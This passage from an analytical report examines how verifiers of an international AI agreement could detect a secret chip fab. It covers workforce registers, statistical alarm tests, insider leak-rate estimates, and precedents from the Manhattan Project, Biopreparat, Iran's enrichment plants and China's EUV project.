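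Waiting five years for a better test would give the state time to finish the fab and fill a data centre with chips. A sensible verifier would run both a strict yearly test for sudden departures and a long-period test for gradual ones.

Another option is a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which keeps a running total of suspicious results and raises the alarm when the total passes a set level. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) used simulated nuclear shipments to test a version that combines two kinds of data. Over 1,000 trials, it detected diversions sooner than methods that analysed each kind separately, whatever the false-alarm rate. A workforce verifier could similarly combine headcounts with social insurance records or toolmakers' service logs. However, the simulation had 1,000 data points for learning what normal shipments look like, while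 a yearly workforce account would provide about ten in a decade. Monthly payroll data would provide more.

### What an alarm would justify

An alarm is stronger evidence when the test is better at telling guilty countries from honest ones. Suppose the verifier thinks, before seeing the account, that there is a 10% chance that a country has a secret fab. An alarm on the register raises that to 57% if the register lists the whole crew and to 25% if it lists only 60 veterans. An alarm on the general count raises it to only 13%, because honest countries set off that alarm almost as often as guilty ones.

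An alarm from the register would give the verifier grounds to ask questions, though none of these figures would justify an accusation. The verifier would first check its own records, then ask the state where the untraced people work. The register makes this follow-up fairly easy because it names each missing person. Suppose the verifier cannot trace 130 people, of whom 30 work in the secret fab and 100 are missing for innocent reasons. If it asks to meet ten of them, chosen at random, there is a 93% chance that at least one is from the fab. If the fab had 60 veterans and the other 100 people were still untraced, the chance would be 99%. The state would then have to produce that person at short notice with a convincing account of where they work. A verifier could run this check every year without waiting for an alarm, so the list of names may be more useful than the total.

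Further investigation would need powers beyond workforce accounting. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists interviews with researchers and officials, intelligence gathering, and international search warrants and inspections among the measures against covert projects. An unexplained gap in the workforce account would help investigators decide where to use these measures. If people had disappeared from one department of a company, for example, investigators could interview their former colleagues.

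A state might refuse to cooperate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests that an agreement could define refusal itself as a violation, and notes that nuclear inspectors may treat refusal as a sign of something worse. But a government would have a legitimate reason to withhold a register of its 5,000 most experienced chip engineers, because foreign companies could use it to recruit them and foreign spies to target them. The parties would have to agree in advance who could see the names, perhaps only a small inspectorate working inside the country.

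Nuclear inspectors' experience suggests that an alarm can go unresolved for a long time. Lyman describes a Japanese plutonium fuel plant where the amount of plutonium unaccounted for grew to about 69 kg by 1994. The operator attributed this to powder stuck inside the equipment, but the instruments measuring the powder were too imprecise to rule out diversion. The operator refused to cut the equipment open until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. It then spent $100 million removing and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that less than 10 kg remained unexplained. A government could drag out a dispute about missing engineers in the same way, while a secret fab would need only about three years for start-up and production.

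Real losses can also have innocent causes. At the British reprocessing plant Thorp, an accounting discrepancy in March 2005 was the first sign that liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium had leaked from a broken pipe. The leak had begun about eight months earlier. A real gap in a workforce account could likewise come from a new company that had failed to register, or from a few hundred engineers who had moved abroad for better pay.

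### What a clean account would leave open

A year without an alarm is only limited evidence against a secret fab. Suppose the probability of one starts at the same 10%. If the register raises no alarm, that probability falls to about 4% if the whole crew would have been listed, but only to 9% if just 60 veterans would have been. If a general workforce count raises no alarm, it stays at almost exactly 10%.

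If the remainder on the register is exactly zero, the verifier can claim with 95% confidence that no more than about 165 listed engineers are missing. If the remainder is just below the alarm line, that limit rises to about 330. For the general count, the corresponding limits are about 2,100 and 4,300. Even the lowest limit, 165, is more than the 115 to 140 engineers the programme needs once its process works.

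## How likely a crew of that size is to be exposed

One member can give away a crew that is too small for workforce accounting to notice. About 250 people would know what the secret fab is for, and any of them might defect, confide in the wrong friend or lose a laptop. The simplest estimate gives every insider the same probability, p, of exposing the project in any one year:

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − p)^(people × years)

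A programme of 1,000 people that lasts five years requires 5,000 person-years of secrecy. Let p be the chance that one person exposes the programme in a given year. If p is 4 in a million, the chance of exposure over the five years is about 2%. At 1 in 10,000 it is 39%, and at 1 in 1,000 it is 99%. The answer depends almost entirely on p, which nobody has measured well.

### Where the lowest rate comes from

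Grimes (2016) derived the rate of 4 in a million in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, which examined whether people could have kept a faked Moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure secret. He worked backwards from three secrets that came out: PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and unsound forensic work at the FBI's laboratory. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of having come out by the time it did, and solved for the rate.

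For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 NSA staff as insiders for six years, which gives 4.09 in a million. Tuskegee, with 6,700 people over 25 years, gives 4.20 in a million. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gives 245 in a million, about 60 times as high as the other two.

Grimes deliberately used headcounts that were too high. Assuming more insiders lowers the estimated chance that each one exposes the secret, and he wanted his estimate to favor the conspirators. If only 1,000 people at the NSA had known about PRISM, the same method would give a chance of about 120 in a million for each insider.

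The table applies four rates to the secret fab. Five years allows for up to two years of construction, one of start-up and two of production.

| Who could expose the fab | 4 in a million | 100 in a million | 245 in a million | 1,000 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 250 who know its purpose | 0.5% | 12% | 26% | 71% |
| 445, if everyone working there regularly finds out | 0.9% | 20% | 42% | 89% |
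| All 1,000 or so people involved | 2% | 39% | 71% | 99% |

Grimes's formula gives slightly lower probabilities because it caps the expected number of leaks at one a year. For 1,000 people over five years, it gives 38% instead of 39% at a leak rate of 100 in a million, and 96% instead of 99% at 1,000 in a million.

### What is wrong with the rate

The most serious objection to Grimes's estimate is that nobody can count the secrets that never came out, so nobody can work out what fraction fail. Hagen (2022) makes this point in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, following the philosopher David Coady. If only one in ten programmes like PRISM had come out within six years, instead of one in two, the rate would be about a seventh of Grimes's figure. Grimes accepts that his sample may bias the rate upwards, but argues that his inflated headcounts bias it downwards by more. That is plausible for PRISM,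 where most NSA staff probably knew nothing, but it is still a guess because the size of both errors is unknown.

Leaks are also correlated, because people on the same team share grievances and fears, and the same security officers watch them. Suppose insiders always talked in groups of ten, with the same average number of leakers. At a leak rate of 100 in a million per person per year, the chance that a crew of 1,000 would be exposed over five years would fall from 39% to 5%, because there would be a tenth as many separate occasions for a leak.

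Uncertainty about a state's discipline has a similar effect. If a verifier thinks p is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000 in a million, the programme's chance of exposure is 5% in the first case and 99% in the second, which averages 52%. Putting the average p into the formula instead gives 92%, which is far too high.

Crews also change in size. In a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that Grimes mishandled this. In his curves for a shrinking group, the probability that the secret has already come out falls over time, which is impossible. The handling editor agreed but noted that the results for groups of constant size were unaffected. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) correctly added up the risk over time but kept the 2016 rate. Another commenter objected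 that three cases, one with a rate more than 50 times higher than the others, cannot support any general rate. This criticism is fair, so the table is more useful for showing how much the result depends on p than for any single percentage.

Even a real leak may come too late or persuade nobody. Hagen notes that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their purpose. With 1,000 people and an annual leak risk of 100 in a million per person, the chance of exposure is 26% in the first three years, before steady production begins, and a further 13% in the two production years. About a third of all exposures would come after the fab started delivering chips. If the leak came in the last month, the verifier would have to look for 100,000 H100-equivalents as well as the fab.

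Leaks are not always believed. Hagen gives the example of Lloyd Jowers, who confessed to a small part in the killing of Martin Luther King and implicated government agencies. A civil jury agreed with him, but the US government dismissed the story. A tip about a fab is easier to check because the fab is at a fixed location, though whether anyone can check it depends on the inspection rights in the agreement.

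### Three secret weapons programmes

Older state projects provide a rough test, although they too are cases that became public. All of them were trying to hide more people than the fab would need.

| Project | People | Time until exposure | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About 125,000 at its peak in 1944 | About two years to the Soviet Union, three to the public | Soviet spies inside the project, then an American announcement |
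| Biopreparat | More than 30,000 at its peak | About 16 years | An institute director defected |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | No reliable figure | One to two years from the start of construction | An exiled opposition group announced it |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | No reliable figure | Two to three years from the start of construction | Western intelligence services found it |

The Soviet Union had detailed information about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, well before the American public learned of the bomb in August 1945, although people often cite the project as proof that a government can keep an enormous secret. Most of the project's workers did not know what they were making, but Klaus Fuchs, a theoretical physicist, and Ted Hall, who volunteered as a spy at 19, separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb. Having two sources reassured Soviet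 scientists that the design was genuine.

Historians have identified at least half a dozen Soviet sources in the project. If 10,000 people understood its purpose for an average of two years each, six spies among them would imply a rate of 300 in a million per year, more than 70 times Grimes's figure of 4 in a million. The 10,000 is an assumption, but the true number would have to be more than 700,000 to bring the rate down to Grimes's.

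Most of these spies acted out of political conviction and passed the secret to the side they sympathised with. As far as historians know, neither Germany nor Japan found out how far the project had got. Security officers could not be selective about recruits, because the project needed nearly every qualified physicist it could get. A secret fab would face the same constraint in recruiting its 30 to 60 veterans of a 7 nm process. The verifier's chance of learning about the fab from one of them depends on whether any sympathises with the agreement, for instance because they think secret AI development is dangerous.

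In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British researchers had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. This informal workforce accounting worked because the field was small and its members normally published. Process engineers at chip companies rarely publish, so their silence would reveal much less.

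Biopreparat is a better match for a state that punishes informants. The Soviet Union set it up in the early 1970s as a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation and used it to develop biological weapons, in violation of a treaty it had signed. Western governments were suspicious, especially after an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979. But no insider gave them a detailed account until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy director, followed in 1992.

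If all 30,000 people at Biopreparat had known its purpose for 16 years, one defection would imply a rate of about 2 in a million per person per year. If 5,000 had known, the rate would be about 13 in a million. Even at the higher rate, a secret fab with 250 insiders would have less than a 2% chance of exposure in five years. One defection is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and potential defectors from Biopreparat had no inspectors to approach, because the treaty provided for none. Still, the case is strong evidence against the idea that someone always talks within a few years.

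### What inspectors missed in Iran

IAEA inspectors visited Iran's declared nuclear sites throughout the 1990s but did not find its undeclared work. In August 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed the enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. The agency then investigated and reported in November 2003 that Iran had concealed enrichment work for 18 years. The concealed activities included importing uranium from China in 1991 and testing centrifuges with uranium gas at a workshop in Tehran.

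Part of the failure came from the rules. Iran's arrangements with the agency at the time did not require it to declare a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so building Natanz in secret was not yet a breach. An AI agreement could close that gap by requiring states to declare a fab before construction begins. The rest of the failure came from inspecting only the sites Iran had declared.

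Inspectors were effective once they knew where to look. In 2003 they took swabs at the Tehran workshop and found particles of enriched uranium, even though Iran had refurbished the building. The second secret plant, Fordow, was inside a mountain near Qom. American, British and French leaders announced its existence in September 2009, a few days after Iran had written to the agency about it, apparently because Iran had learned that others knew. Natanz and Fordow both became public before they had enriched any uranium.

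Both leads came from outside the agency, as is usual in nuclear inspections. The exposure model counts only leaks from insiders, so it omits an important way a secret fab could be found. Satellites, intercepted messages and purchase records can expose a project even if every member stays loyal. But an enrichment plant is a known kind of target, and intelligence services had been watching Iran's nuclear purchases for years. They would need a comparable effort to find a secret fab in a country with dozens of legitimate ones.

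### Two precedents in the chip industry

China's secret project to copy ASML's EUV machines is the closest precedent in subject matter. Reuters revealed it in December 2025 in Potkin's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, which relied on two people with knowledge of the project. By early 2025, a team of former ASML engineers had finished a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. According to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*, engineers in the compound worked under false names and the project was classified under national security rules.

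Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* describes the prototype as the result of a six-year government effort. Asia Times reports that Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes across the country, and that thousands of engineers are taking part. It also reports that the government wants working chips from the machine by 2028, though the sources thought 2030 was more realistic. All of this coverage relays the Reuters investigation, so it adds detail but no independent confirmation.

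Despite false names and classification, the project came to light at least two years before it was due to make a chip. If 2,000 engineers had known about it for six years, one exposure would imply a rate of about 80 in a million per person per year. If only 500 had understood what they were part of, the rate would be about 330 in a million. Both are far above the rate for Biopreparat, even though China also punishes people who reveal state secrets. China today has far more contact with foreign journalists and companies than the Soviet Union did. The project also broke no international agreement, so its members may have felt freer to talk about an achievement than the crew of an illegal fab would.

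The recruitment of the ASML veterans is less encouraging for workforce accounting. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) quotes a China watcher calling it a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. Although the specialists all came from one well-known employer, the public learned where they had gone only because people inside the project talked.

The fabs linked to Huawei show what outsiders can find without a leak. Patel and colleagues used ownership records, estimates of machine purchases and satellite images to trace a network of companies that Huawei controls, covering chipmaking materials, machines, memory and processors. One member, Pengjin High-Tech, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a US-sanctioned maker of advanced processors. Pengjin was not under sanctions and could import almost any machine. Patel and colleagues suspect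 that the two would share equipment.

The network was conspicuous because of its size. Patel and colleagues estimate that it would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking machines in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. If the secret fab's 105 tools averaged $5 million each, they would cost about $525 million, or 7% of that year's purchases. A state could order them through a declared company and move some of them later. Patel and colleagues describe this weakness in the export controls, which let a buyer have machines delivered to a warehouse and then install them in any fab. They don't give headcounts, and their evidence shows the buildings exist but not what runs inside them.

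For 250 insiders over five years, the chance of exposure is below 2% at Biopreparat's rate, 10% to 34% at the EUV project's rates, and about 31% at the Manhattan Project's. For a country like China, 10% is a reasonable central estimate, and a verifier should not count on more than about a one-in-three chance that an insider will expose the fab unprompted.

### Making it easier to talk

An agreement could try to raise that rate. Baker and colleagues propose three ways to get information from people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They designed these mainly to oversee AI developers and data centres, where hundreds of people typically work on a large model, but the methods carry over to chipmaking. They consider the methods simple and unusually quick to set up, but say it is unclear how effective they would be, because that depends on the number and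 loyalty of accomplices.

Under their proposed whistleblower programme, a state would regularly send relevant employees to an office secured by the verifier, because ordinary secure messaging does not protect someone whose computer the state has tampered with or whose room has a camera. Every visit would last the same time, so the state could not tell from its length who had talked. The programme could offer money and asylum. As a precedent for rewards, they cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting fines and awarded about $600 million in 2023. To discourage invented stories, the verifier could pay only for claims it had confirmed independently.

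If everyone on a register of 5,000 experienced chip engineers visited once a year, the office would receive 20 people per working day, which is manageable. But the full-time crew of a secret fab would have left declared work and the state would not send them, so the verifier would meet only the engineers still in declared work.

Some of those people would know the secret, including about five mask makers and ten chip designers. A programme that included mask shops and chip-design companies would reach all 15. If each has a 5% chance, over the whole programme, of confessing or giving something away in an interview, the chance that at least one does so is 54%. If each has a 1% chance, it is 14%. No one knows which figure is closer, and both calculations assume that the 15 people behave independently, which a well-prepared group would not.

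Baker and colleagues also suggest that employees can check a government's declarations against what they have seen, even if they don't suspect anything is wrong. Such checks may matter more for a fab. A pipe fitter who believes he worked on a declared fab would notice that its address was missing from the list of declared sites. In the running example, about 800 people see only part of the work, and a public list with addresses would make many of them possible witnesses. At 100 in a million, increasing the number of potential informants from 250 to 1,000 raises the chance of exposure from 12% to 39%. A state could reduce this risk by building the fab inside a declared site, since the address would then be on the list.

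### Informants in a state that punishes them

All of these measures are weaker where the state can retaliate. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a state might choose accomplices for loyalty and divide the work so that few of them understand it, and that rewards and legal protection may not overcome these precautions. Asylum protects an engineer who gets out, but his parents and children may still be in the country. A state could also search visitors, question them afterwards, or send impostors in place of the real employees. To catch impostors, Baker and colleagues suggest testing whether visitors have the knowledge their jobs require. A process engineer could probably expose a fake etching specialist within minutes.

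A small crew also endangers the informant. If inspectors arrive at the fab a week after a visit, the security service has only 250 people to investigate, and fewer if it knows who visited. The verifier could protect its source by waiting, or by including the address in a round of inspections that looks random, but waiting gives the fab more time to make chips.

Interviews can expose a secret fab even if no worker chooses to betray the state, because a person with a false job history may contradict himself or his supposed colleagues. Baker and colleagues say better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but advise against developing them because governments could abuse them. Without better lie detectors, interviewers have to ask about details that a cover story is unlikely to include, such as who repaired a particular machine last month.

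Of the three, only national intelligence services can work without the state's cooperation. They can recruit a source who never visits an official office, and the host state may not realise it for years. Soviet intelligence did this in the Manhattan Project, and American and British investigators identified Fuchs, one of its sources, only in 1949. But other governments can't easily check an intelligence service's claims, and some are wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials relied on a defector's invented account of mobile biological weapons laboratories. Baker and colleagues therefore list intelligence as harder for third parties to verify. An agreement would need a way for such a claim to trigger an inspection without the service having to name its source.

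A state that learned from Pasechnik's defection would forbid its secret crew to travel abroad. The 30 to 60 veterans would be on a register of experienced engineers, so a verifier could ask why they had stopped attending conferences and visiting suppliers. The rest of the crew, who are graduates and engineers from older processes, may never have travelled for work, so the verifier would see no change.
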